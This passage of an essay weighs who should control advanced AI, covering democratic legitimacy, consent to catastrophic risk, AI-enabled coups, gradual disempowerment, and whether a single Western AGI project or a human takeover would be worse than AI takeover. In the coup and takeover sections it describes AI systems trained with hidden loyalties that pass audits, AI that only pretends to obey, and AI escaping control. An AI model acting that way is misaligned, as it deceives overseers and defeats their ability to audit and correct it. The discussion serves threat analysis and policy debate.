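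Even judging choices by multiplying the chance of each outcome by its score is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk, by Sven Ove Hansson, distinguishes pessimism from caution. Pessimists think bad outcomes are more likely than the evidence suggests. Cautious people may have the odds right, but they choose whatever makes the worst outcomes least likely, even if the average result is worse. Because cautious people haven't got any facts wrong, a developer can't answer them with evidence as it could pessimists.

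Experts are also not noticeably more consistent about risk than other people. Dahl cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which a disease threatens 600 people. Most respondents prefer a programme that saves 200 for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the researchers reworded the same options, most people switched, and sophisticated respondents did so as often as naive ones.

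### Whether good intentions are enough

Even if the experts had all the moral and technical knowledge they needed, Dahl would still ask whether they could be relied on to use it for everyone else's benefit. He cites Lord Acton's warning that power tends to corrupt and John Stuart Mill's view that people's interests are secure only when they are able and willing to defend those interests themselves. He treats both as practical rules rather than laws of nature, and thinks the twentieth century bore them out. He adds that nobody has found a satisfactory way to choose guardians, train them, or remove the ones who turn out badly.

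Karpf makes much the same argument about Anthropic. He trusts Amodei's conscience more than Sam Altman's or Elon Musk's, but says that commercial ambitions bend good intentions in utterly predictable ways. He would rather government use the powers it already has, and cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could be far more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

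One reply is that experts can hold power democratically, as central bankers do. Rost (2026) says in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that such delegation works because a legislature or electorate can watch what the experts do, judge how well they do it and take the power back. Dahl does not object to such delegation, but he says guardianship is different because the people who hand over their authority have no lawful way to recover it.

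But he worried that delegation could turn into guardianship without anybody deciding it should. In a passage from the book that Foreign Policy In Focus reprints, he says that if most people don't know enough to set safe terms for the experts, they have alienated their authority, not delegated it. The system is then a guardianship in practice, though it keeps the outward forms of democracy. The lecture gives an example in which elected presidents had the authority to launch nuclear weapons but didn't know what was in the briefcase that held their codes. The official in charge of the briefcase from Lyndon Johnson's time to Jimmy Carter's later wrote that no president he knew of had received an update on its contents, although they changed constantly.

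The same could happen to an AI agency with a good statute if Congress had nobody who could tell when the agency, or the companies it oversees, had made a mistake. For delegation to be real, legislators need some independent means of checking, and they have to use it, though they don't need to understand every detail of a model.

Elected governments can be reckless too. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes a CBS interview in which Amodei says that a single government could abuse AI just as easily as a single company could. Dahl admits that democracies make mistakes, but holds that leaders of undemocratic regimes made the worst mistakes of his century, and that a people allowed to make mistakes can learn from them.

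His answer is weaker for AI than for most things. Nobody learns from a mistake that kills everyone, and the risk of such a mistake is why people want a competent minority to decide. His historical evidence also comes largely from authoritarian states that controlled the whole of public life, so it is less relevant to a small body with power over a few technical decisions. The arguments about moral choices and risk don't have this problem, because they apply even to a narrow decision such as whether to train one model.

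### How far good results count

Estlund cares about the quality of democratic decisions as well as the procedure, although defenders of expert rule sometimes accuse democrats of caring only about procedure. If only fairness mattered, he points out, people could settle elections by tossing a coin, which gives everybody an equal chance and costs much less. Hardly anyone would accept that, and he thinks this is because people expect a vote to be at least somewhat intelligent.

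Estlund's model is the jury. When a properly run trial ends in a conviction, the jailer has a duty to keep the prisoner locked up, even if the jailer thinks the verdict is wrong. The jailer would have no such duty if trials reached their verdicts at random. So a verdict is binding partly because trials tend to get things right, but a particular verdict can be binding even when it is wrong. Estlund thinks democratic laws work the same way, within limits, and calls the theory epistemic proceduralism. A more accurate method may well exist. A brilliant detective, for example, might judge guilt more accurately than the jury, but would still have no right to punish the people it acquits.

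He uses what he calls normative consent to explain why people who never agreed to such a system should obey it. If it would be wrong for you to refuse a decent jury system when offered the chance to accept it, the system has the same authority over you as if you had accepted.

An AI laboratory that evades an elected government's decision because it thinks it knows better is acting rather like the detective. But the government's decision has authority only if the process behind it tends to do better than chance. Estlund himself says that a democracy of mostly selfish and uninformed voters would lack the features its authority depends on. If legislatures were hopeless at making decisions about AI, his theory would give people much less reason to obey them.

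Jason Brennan, a philosopher who defends rule by the well-informed, argues that keeping uninformed and irrational voters from voting would at least be less unjust than letting everyone vote, as Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* reports. He says that incompetence can be a reason to deny people power over others, so he doesn't need to claim that expertise entitles anyone to rule. This is a serious argument, because bad voters impose their choices on everybody else. But it applies to companies as well as voters, and it would justify keeping AI away from reckless developers more easily than it would justify leaving AI to any particular careful one.

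### Risks that nobody accepted

Most of this, like Raz's account, is about the right to give orders. Exposing people to danger requires a separate argument, which the companies' critics have made somewhat angrily.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about the ideas behind the AI industry, calls the companies' conduct "a form of tyranny" in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, because they are building, without anybody's permission, something they say could kill everyone. Torres imagines a fertiliser company in Toronto whose chief executive announces a new compound that might blow up and kill everyone in North America, and says the police would arrive within the hour. Yet Amodei puts the danger from AI at 25 per cent and Musk puts it at 20 per cent, according to figures Torres cites. These estimates cover the technology as a whole, not one model, but even the patients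 in the example above would refuse odds like those.

Torres also uses Altman's own words to criticize OpenAI. In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that if he weren't involved, he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" He said the company was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board, but OpenAI never set up the board.

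Garrison Lovely, a journalist who wrote a book on the race to AGI, argues that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build the technology at all. "No one voted for this," he writes. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project once convened about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Anthropic's model Claude. Lovely objects that Anthropic chose whether and how to use their answers, and asked them only how they would adjust the product. Amodei has replied to critics that his essays constantly call for legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. In the CBS interview, he suggested joint oversight by several elected governments, which he said would take years.

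Lovely compares this with Amodei's forecast that powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. If both are right, the public will get a say only after the most important decision has been made. I think the criticism is sound, but Lovely goes too far in concluding that Amodei would never accept a fully subordinate position, since the November principles would let a government stop Anthropic's training runs.

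James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, is more suspicious of the warnings. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he argues that by talking of catastrophe, executives have made themselves humanity's "reluctant guardians" and made public deliberation look like a luxury. He thinks questions about surveillance, workplace automation and even whether to pursue AGI are choices about values. Citizens don't need to understand backpropagation, the method by which neural networks learn, to decide whether the police should use software that predicts crime, just as people can debate transport policy without knowing how engines work.

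O'Sullivan and Torres can't both be entirely right about the danger. If talk of extinction is mainly a way to gain power, the companies haven't imposed the large risk of extinction that Torres describes. O'Sullivan was writing in December 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face, and it is harder now to treat dangerous autonomous AI as far off, but his point about value choices doesn't depend on how large or how near the risk is.

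### Why consent is too strict, and what might replace it

A rule that nobody may impose a risk on people who haven't agreed to it would forbid nearly everything. As Hansson explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any resident of a town could then veto anyone else's driving there, and the result would be a society of stalemates. Companies can't avoid the problem by treating chatbot use as consent. Many of the people at risk don't use chatbots, and, as Estlund says, people can't consent without meaning to.

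Philosophers have proposed several weaker tests, one of which forbids only risks above a certain size. Robert Nozick saw no clear reason why stealing a penny should violate someone's rights while a small chance of a large harm should not. Any cut-off looks arbitrary, but a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe would exceed almost all of them. British safety regulators, for example, treat a risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year as the most that an industrial site may impose on a member of the public.

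Another approach, which Holm examines in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, permits some risks but requires those who impose them to compensate the people affected. This would work reasonably well for a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital's computers for a day, but after a catastrophe there may be nobody left to pay compensation or receive it.

A third option is to ask what people would agree to if they didn't know their place in society. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, which suggests turning down the model. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose the best average result, in which case the answer again depends on how bad the catastrophe is. Imagined consent therefore leaves the patients and the parents with the same disagreement.

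Hansson's own proposal seems the most useful. Under it, everyone has a right not to face risks from other people's actions, but this right can be overridden when the risk is part of a fair system that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but all of them get to drive. A Bolivian farmer has no comparable exchange with an AI company in San Francisco. She can't expose its shareholders to a similar risk, and her share of the benefits depends on decisions the company hasn't made yet. AI could come closer to meeting this standard if its makers greatly reduced the danger and guaranteed that people like her would benefit. They would also need to give her some say over the terms, which raises the question of whose say counts.

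### Which public?

If Congress authorised the most dangerous kinds of training after a long debate and an election fought on the subject, American developers could claim a democratic mandate. But only about 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States, and a catastrophe would also harm people in other countries.

The Swedish philosopher Christian Munthe (1997) described a smaller case of this in the Baltic. He argued that Swedes and Danes are free to choose a technological risk for themselves, but that their choice also puts citizens of the other Baltic states at extra risk without giving them a say. An opinion piece on Common Dreams draws a similar lesson from the nuclear age, arguing that no nation can protect itself from a technology capable of causing catastrophe everywhere. Rost notes that some prominent researchers now want explicit consent from humanity as a whole before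 anyone builds superintelligence.

It isn't clear what would count as humanity's consent, and no arrangement could ask people who haven't been born. If every state had to agree, each would have a veto, and the problem with the cars would return on a larger scale. A worldwide majority vote would need an organiser that doesn't exist and free campaigning in countries that don't allow it. Governments can negotiate, but some have never faced a fair election, and they would be speaking for billions of people. Amodei's combination of elected governments has a better claim to legitimacy than any one of them, but it would still leave out everyone in China, who would face the same danger, and possibly many democracies with no AI industry.

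A national vote still has value. American voters who let an American developer go ahead risk the Bolivian farmer's life as well as their own. If they stop the developer, they may delay a medicine she needs, and a less careful developer abroad may gain ground, but they don't themselves create a new danger to her. One country's voters therefore have a much stronger claim to forbid such a project than to approve it on the world's behalf.

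## The danger objection: what a small group could do with advanced AI

A vote could give an American project authority over Americans, but the people running it would be just as dangerous if they later stopped listening to voters. Critics who fear the power of a competent minority can grant that its members mean well and that their AI does what they intend. Solving alignment even adds to this fear, because a system that reliably follows its operators' wishes would carry out any order they gave.

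Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes in detail how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Forethought is a research group that studies how the world should prepare for advanced AI. In an AI-enabled coup, AI systems do the work that once needed many human supporters. The researchers have in mind systems far more capable than those of 2025, which would be better than the best human experts at hacking, weapons design and political strategy, and able to control robots that replace soldiers.

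### Why seizing power takes so many people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to run the ministries and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but the commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Mature democracies hardly ever have military coups. Forethought attributes this to soldiers being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to be loyal too.

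A small group with a large AI workforce could do without human soldiers and civil servants. Forethought estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a leading company could afford to run 1 to 10 billion copies, each working about five times as many hours as a person. That would equal 5 to 50 billion human workers. The estimate depends heavily on the efficiency assumption, but even a hundredth of that number would be larger than any army or civil service.

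The most direct danger is an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. Suppose an army buys combat robots during a crisis. The head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief, and the designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority. Later the head of state gives an illegal order, and some of the robots carry it out.

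A better rule would be hard to write. It would have to specify what a robot does when the president and the courts disagree about what is legal, or when the robot can't tell. Commanders may not want machines that question their orders in battle, and a clever leader could use AI to draft justifications that the robots would accept. The leader also wouldn't need to control the whole army. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough for some coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

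AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A chief executive who has replaced most engineers with obedient AI systems could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive, and to ensure that each later generation passes on that loyalty. Years later, the army might buy a descendant of those systems. Its tests before the purchase might not reveal the loyalty, because the systems could put great effort into passing and the tampering would have happened long before the army was involved.

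Forethought judged in 2025 that giving an AI model a hidden loyalty would still be very difficult, because it took a lot of technical work that colleagues would probably notice, and researchers could train only crude deception into models. If AI research were automated, there would be no colleagues to notice. Detection methods will improve too, so it isn't clear that hiding a loyalty will become easier than finding one. But an outside auditor may have weaker AI than the company it is auditing, and less access to the training data.

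A small group could also become dangerous without military robots if nobody else had AI as good as its own. It might find weaknesses in every military network at once, build weapons in secret, or get better political advice than all its opponents combined. Forethought expects rising costs and faster automated research to reduce the number of leading projects. Within each project, fewer people may have access to the best models.

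Keeping a dangerous hacking model from the public is usually the responsible choice for a laboratory, and so is restricting which employees can use it. But together these precautions leave a few senior people with a capability that nobody else has, and the chief executive may well be exempt from the restrictions.

Forethought's fictional example shows how the dangers could combine under a leader with understandable motives. Dr Nathan Reeves runs an American government project to build superintelligence and gradually replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He starts to fear that the Pentagon will turn the technology into a weapon. He follows the advice of an AI that only he can consult and makes all future systems secretly loyal to him. When the president later escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves sends robots to surround the White House. The story isn't evidence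 that this will happen, but Reeves does much of the damage while trying to keep a dangerous technology away from reckless people, which is also the usual reason for wanting a competent minority to control AI.

Powerful people have good reason to stop one another from seizing power, since each would lose from another's coup. Forethought thinks precautions such as audits and shared access could greatly reduce the risk if governments and companies adopt them in time.

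### Losing influence without a coup

People can at least see a coup and resist it. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes slower routes to a similar result. One route would weaken governments' selfish reasons to look after their citizens, who do the work, pay the taxes and may rebel if life gets bad enough. If AI did most of the work and a few AI companies paid most of the tax, a government could neglect its citizens and lose little, but it could hardly risk offending the companies.

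*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that something like this could happen even if nobody tries to seize power. It says that as AI replaces human labour and thought, people lose some of the control they exercise deliberately, through voting or choosing what to buy. They also lose the influence they have simply because institutions can't function without them.

Oil states are a rough comparison, because their governments can also get revenue from something other than their citizens' work. Many are autocracies, though political scientists dispute how much oil is to blame. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive this kind of income. But Norway still needs its workers, so oil has tested its institutions less severely than advanced AI could.

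In Hadshar's other slow route, a few people gain power because the rest are uninformed or manipulated. Companies and officials have reasons to hide what their systems can do, and events may move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. Many people may come to depend on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them. Lobbyists could target every member of Congress with a personal campaign of persuasion, including superhuman help with re-election. Hadshar admits that this is the least studied part of the argument, and that people may be harder to manipulate than she fears.

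In her invented scenario, a council of officials and laboratory executives controls American AI development. The president proposes to block a merger between two AI companies. The council's economic models, which run on one of those companies' systems, predict economic collapse and a Chinese victory if the merger fails, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger hear that it is in the national interest.

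Elections could continue even as power becomes concentrated. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines people voting for whoever offers them the best material benefits while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Her interviewer, Qureshi, quotes her as doubting that checks and balances that developed over centuries at human speed will carry over to AI speeds.

AI also gives ordinary people new ways to resist. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) reports that AI has become a crucial tool of repression, but that it also helps activists to organise and makes it far harder for autocrats to hide corruption. If companies keep competing to sell good models to everyone, this may also spread power. Both benefits depend on the public having access to models nearly as good as those the powerful use.

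### How likely it is, and who would do it

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. The pseudonymous post, which Forethought's newsletter also carried, assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves alignment. It came out on 26 November 2026.

The figure is mostly judgement. It comes from combining nonplus's gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. A model like this can keep someone's opinions consistent with each other, but there are no similar cases to check them against.

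Other guesses are much higher. The forum post *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives a probability above 50 per cent that the world is heading for stable autocracy by default. Its writer used a simulation and expects to be wrong in specific ways. The two figures don't measure the same thing, since an autocracy can have far more than 25 people at the top.

Most of the risk in nonplus's estimate involves presidents, prime ministers or dictators. The two most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a top AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8 per cent, mainly because nonplus thinks their own government could notice the threat and use its powers against them.

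This division also depends on judgement, but the reasoning is plausible. Governments already have armies, police and courts. A company would have to acquire or defeat such powers, while a president would only have to escape the limits on the office's existing powers.

### What changes when officials take over

Putting officials in charge to reduce the danger from companies could make things worse if nonplus is roughly right, because it would weaken the smaller threat by strengthening the larger one. Hadshar similarly warns that oversight might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. A company has a government above it, whereas a head of government answers to legislators, judges and voters, and in the last resort to soldiers who may refuse an order. An obedient AI workforce could weaken all of these checks on a head of government.

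How much worse the danger would be depends on which powers the officials get. An official who can direct the finished models gains an AI workforce, while an agency that can only stop a training run does not. Amodei's November principles would mostly give officials the power to stop things, so they are safer in this respect than a government project that reports to the president. But officials could still use a power to block to favour one friendly company, which would create the alliance between government and company that worries nonplus.

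A 2026 dispute gave some idea of how a government might use its strength. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute a warning shot. It supports nonplus's view that governments can discipline AI companies, but it also shows that officials may want fewer limits on an AI system than its makers do.

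### Power that nobody has abused

On one view, a small group with this much power wrongs other people even if it never does anything bad. This view draws on the republican idea of freedom, which the philosopher Philip Pettit did most to revive and set out in *Republicanism* (1997). Pettit thinks freedom requires more than nobody getting in your way, because a slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still unfree. The master could interfere at any moment without having to answer to anyone, so the slave has to watch the master's moods and keep on the master's good side. Pettit calls this condition domination, which means being subject to another's unchecked power, even if that power is used kindly or not at all.

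Suppose a laboratory has a model that could shut down any country's electricity, but the laboratory's leaders would never use it that way. Everyone else's safety would still depend on their goodwill. Foreign ministers would take care not to annoy them, and journalists might hesitate to write about them. Even a spotless record wouldn't remove the problem. On Pettit's account, the remedy is an outside check that works whether or not the leaders agree with it.

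Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two defenders of the rival view, reply that freedom depends on how probable interference is. If the master is almost certain never to interfere, they see little loss of freedom. Pettit answers that people could then make themselves free by flattering the powerful, which is hard to accept as freedom.

A different objection, from Thomas Simpson, is that any large enough group of citizens could overpower everyone else if they joined forces, so nobody is ever free from domination. This objection is weaker when the group is small and has its own AI workforce. Millions of citizens would have to coordinate, and any of them could refuse, but the head of an AI project might need nobody's cooperation.

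Pettit thinks a state can have great power without dominating its citizens if they share control of it and can contest what it does. An elected government could therefore run an AI project without dominating its own citizens, provided they could still stop the project after it succeeded. Foreigners would have no such control. Someone who accepts all of this might still choose domination over extinction, because the argument establishes that domination is a harm but not how great a harm.

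### Whom power attracts, and what it does to them

Relying on a careful few also means relying on them to stay careful. Control of superintelligence would bring enormous political power, and the people who most want it may be the least suited to hold it. Hadshar thinks anyone willing to seize power would probably have other bad traits too. A laboratory founded by conscientious people offers some protection at first, but founders retire or their boards replace them, and the laboratory's control of the technology attracts ambitious people to work there.

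Holding power may also change people who begin with good intentions. Hadshar focuses more on incentives than on character, arguing that a ruler whose position is completely secure faces no consequences for breaking promises and so will keep each one only until it becomes inconvenient.

The psychological evidence on whether power corrupts is mixed. DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, found that power made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to their self-image, and less selfish if it mattered a lot. This gives some support to choosing leaders for their character. But the stakes in such experiments are tiny, and nobody has tested how power affects people who expect to rule for ever.

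Hadshar mentions some arguments on the other side but doesn't find them compelling. People might take control reluctantly, to stop a race to build unsafe AI, and turn out to want the best for everybody. A ruler with no fear of losing power would have less reason to censor or torture opponents. AI might also make the world so rich that people with no political influence lived better than today's billionaires.

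Even sincere rulers can be wrong about what is good. If a well-meaning Roman or Victorian government had been able to make its values permanent, slavery or the subjection of women might still be policy. Dictators die, and their successors often reverse what they did, but an AI system that ran a government by one person's values could do so indefinitely. If machines did all the work, a strike or an uprising would achieve little.

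### One Western project or several

The danger of a human power grab has to be weighed against the danger of losing control of AI, because some measures reduce one and increase the other. The best-known example is the proposal to merge Western AI companies into a single project, probably under the American government. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the case for such a merger.

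A merger would end the race between Western companies, which tempts them all to neglect safety. One set of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, might also be easier to guard than several. And each separate project is another chance for somebody to build a system that escapes control.

Forethought doubts that these benefits would be large. Regulation could restrain the race without a merger, and competitors have reasons to expose faults in each other's systems. Pooling computing power might lengthen the United States' lead over China, giving it more time to pause. But China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the American model weights, so it is unclear whether a merger would make losing control more or less likely.

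The effect on human power is easier to predict. A single project would have no Western rival with the skill to discover a hidden loyalty in its models, and no competition forcing it to sell its best ones. It would also work more closely with the president than competing companies would. Its founders could write checks and balances into its charter, but Forethought asks what would make the project respect them once it was hugely powerful.

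Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that merging would be "probably net bad". Its researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which is lower than many people's estimates, and they say they haven't modelled the trade-off. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much the conclusion depends on that risk estimate.

Suppose that with several projects, there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of AI and, if people keep control, a 10 per cent chance that a small group uses AI to seize power. Suppose also that merging the projects into one halves the chance of losing control but doubles the chance of a power grab if people keep control. The overall chance of a power grab then rises from 9 per cent (10 per cent of the remaining 90) to 19 per cent (20 per cent of the remaining 95). The table also shows the result if the starting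 risk of losing control is 40 per cent and everything else stays the same.

| Starting risk | Number of projects | Lose control of AI | Human power grab | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Several | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| Low | One | 5% | 19% | 76% |
| High | Several | 40% | 6% | 54% |
| High | One | 20% | 16% | 64% |

When the starting risk of losing control is low, merging cuts that risk by 5 percentage points and raises the risk of a human power grab by 10. Merging is then worthwhile only if a power grab is less than half as bad as losing control. When the starting risk is high, merging cuts it by 20 points and still adds 10 points of power-grab risk, so it is worthwhile if a power grab is less than twice as bad as losing control. If the two disasters were equally bad, merging would break even at a starting risk of 20 per cent.

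The result also depends on the project's checks and on China's reaction. If good checks kept the chance of a power grab to 12 per cent instead of 20, merging in the low-risk case would add only 2.4 percentage points to that risk, and it would be worthwhile unless a power grab were about twice as bad as losing control. But if China reacted so strongly that the risk of losing control fell only from 10 to 9 per cent, and the chance of a power grab were still 20 per cent, merging would be worthwhile only if a power grab were less than about a tenth as bad as losing control.

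Nobody knows the value of any of these inputs. Estimates of the starting risk run from Forethought's figure of under 10 per cent to Soares's of over 90. People even disagree about whether a single project would raise or lower that risk, and the chance of a power grab depends on a charter that nobody has written. The calculation also leaves out the possibilities that terrorists steal the weights or that China wins the race. Forethought advises working to make either arrangement safer, because it thinks the gap between a good and a bad version of each is larger than the gap between one project and several. Its later note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), tentatively favours a project run jointly by several countries, which would at least avoid giving one president sole control.

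### Whether rule by AI would be worse

The last thing to estimate is how bad a human power grab would be compared with an AI takeover. Many people who worry about AI think an AI takeover would clearly be worse. Even selfish human rulers would probably want some people to exist and some of them to be happy, while an AI that had escaped control might want neither, and everybody could die.

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* disputes this. It argues that future AI systems will probably meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, because people fall far short of those standards and current models are more patient, honest and unselfish than people. It concedes that future training will focus more on getting economic work done, which could make the models less nice.

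One reader of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* replied on the forum LessWrong that people there had considered the question before and concluded that a human takeover was probably better in expectation. A comment on the same essay suggests that the average AI may be the wrong thing to look at, because any human or AI that seizes the world is probably worse than average. Human values may not differ very much, so a human usurper might be only somewhat worse than other people. The values of future AI systems are far more uncertain, so an AI that took over could be terrible even if most AI systems were kinder than most people.

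AI takeover may also be the more likely disaster. Greenblatt's first rough estimate of its chance was about 45 per cent under Plan D, in which companies race and a few worried employees do what they can. The 23 per cent that nonplus gives for a human power grab applies only if somebody solves alignment. If that happens in the other 55 per cent of cases, the overall chance of a power grab is about 13 per cent. For the far more cautious Plan A, Greenblatt later put the chance of AI takeover at 19 per cent, and the same calculation then gives about 19 per cent for a power grab too. Plan A would presumably also change the chance of a power grab, so this second comparison is only rough. Still, it suggests that concern about human power should grow as AI becomes easier to control.

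The two dangers can also occur together. *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power, not grant it* argues that superintelligence would not stay under its makers' control unless they built it with extreme care. If so, anyone who used it to seize a country would soon lose the country to the AI. Forethought's coup report also considers a coup that succeeds for a while with AI systems that only pretend to obey. Fear of betrayal might deter some plotters, but others would go ahead because they wrongly believed their AI was loyal. By giving it control of an army, they would make an AI takeover more likely.

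## The case for spreading AI and the decisions about it

If any small group in control of superintelligence would be dangerous, the obvious remedy is to make sure that no such group exists. People who take this view want to spread power over AI widely, but they differ on how. Some want to spread the technology, through open models that anyone can download, many competing developers and investment in defence. Others want to divide the decisions about AI among many institutions, so that none can act alone.

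The public can have access to AI while one government and one company still have the power to take it away. In June 2026 Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards. Three days later, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), the White House put both models under export controls that covered all foreign nationals. Complying was so complicated that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone.

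| | A few actors decide | Many institutions share the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Few can use the technology** | A company picks the organisations that may use its most dangerous model | International bodies must all agree before large AI data centres may keep running |
| **Many can use it** | The public uses a model that the company or its government can withdraw | Anyone can run open models, and several regulators compete |

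### Spreading the technology

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025) that many AI safety proposals put too much control in one place, though she thinks critics are wrong to call AI safety hostile to technology. She borrows the writer Virginia Postrel's distinction between dynamism, a world of constant experiment and competition, and stasis, which puts stability and control first. Her examples of stasis include a 2023 push to license the training of frontier models, attempts to prevent misuse by keeping powerful models from most people, and the long-unquestioned belief that fewer leading AI projects would be better. She also notes that when people in AI safety describe how they hope to win, they nearly always describe a single project building AGI and leave what happens next for later.

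Toner thinks the danger is real, and that an AI takeover would end dynamism too. But she wouldn't count it as success if people avoided a takeover by massively concentrating power. She prefers measures that help outsiders get information and act on it, such as transparency rules, independent auditors and protection for whistleblowers. She also values open models, though she would want some precautions before anyone released a frontier model openly.

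The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect that enforcement would have to become increasingly harsh. Nonproliferation would also create single points of failure. In the 2000s so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that one worm could spread almost everywhere, and a world that depended on two or three AI models would have the same weakness.

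Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. They would put the main defences where attacks arrive. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so training a model to refuse will either obstruct honest users or fail to stop criminals. Spam filters and browser warnings work no matter who wrote the email. They also favour giving defenders powerful AI, because a company can then search its own software for flaws and fix them before an attacker finds them.

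Much of this programme makes sense however AI turns out. Early warning systems and incident reporting, for example, would help against a superintelligence as well as a fraudster. Open models are different, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit, because they could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend promoting open models cautiously and being ready to change course, but a government can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. They also expect AI to transform society over decades, which would leave time to adapt, and their case is much weaker if the change comes faster.

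Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, calls in *d/acc* for technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, without giving more power to central authorities. He imagines a new virus in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, and pocket testers beep when they detect the virus. About 60 per cent of people voluntarily put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, which is enough to end an outbreak that might have been five times worse than COVID-19 in an earlier age.

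Buterin distrusts central control partly because those in control could cause the disaster themselves. He thinks militaries are the most likely source of a catastrophic superintelligence, and governments tend to exempt their own militaries from safety rules. He would rely first on liability, making those who use, supply or develop AI pay for the harm it does. He would also consider making the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks pay, to give everyone with a server or a laboratory a reason to secure it.

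A reader's *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that the programme succeeds only if its followers keep building the approved kinds of technology for generations, even when incentives favour other kinds. Buterin was most persuaded by the criticism that superintelligence may arrive long before the defences do. He responded by proposing a way to slow AI down that no single government or company would control.

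### Spreading the decisions

Soares's list of things that have to go right began with a way to use an early AGI to keep the world safe. Researchers call this a pivotal act, a single action large enough to move humanity off a dangerous path. The usual example is using an AGI to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips AI runs on, so that nobody can build a dangerous rival.

Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) argues that even planning such an act makes the world more dangerous. Rivals who learn of the plan will fear that the laboratory is about to destroy the world by mistake, so they will race to beat it. The laboratory also has to recruit people willing to destroy other companies' property and violate national borders. Its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might take the AI on a thumb drive and use it to pursue their own idea of the greater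 good.

Critch still wants the world to change direction, but through what he calls a pivotal process, in which many institutions each make part of the change. He imagines a much more secure internet and devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any computer that seems to be running a rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act for one laboratory to impose this system, but if several states and companies designed the parts and installed them in their own territories, the change could happen piece by piece and would alarm people less. Critch concedes that this would be very hard to coordinate and doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

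Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that the plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he had written "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such things are. Another reader asked what would happen if the device were in the United States and the rogue AI in China.

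Yudkowsky is right that sharing out the work doesn't make the result any less coercive. But Critch's point about fear still holds, because a country that controls the devices on its own soil has less reason to panic than one that faces a foreign laboratory with the same power. However, Critch's plan would need nearly every state with large data centres to take part, and if one refused, the rest would have to accept the danger or use force.

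Buterin's more precise proposal, if liability weren't enough, is to give the world a way to cut its computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would carry a chip that lets it run only if three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, sign an approval every week. Each signature would cover all the hardware at once, so no government could shut down everyone else's machines and keep its own army's running.

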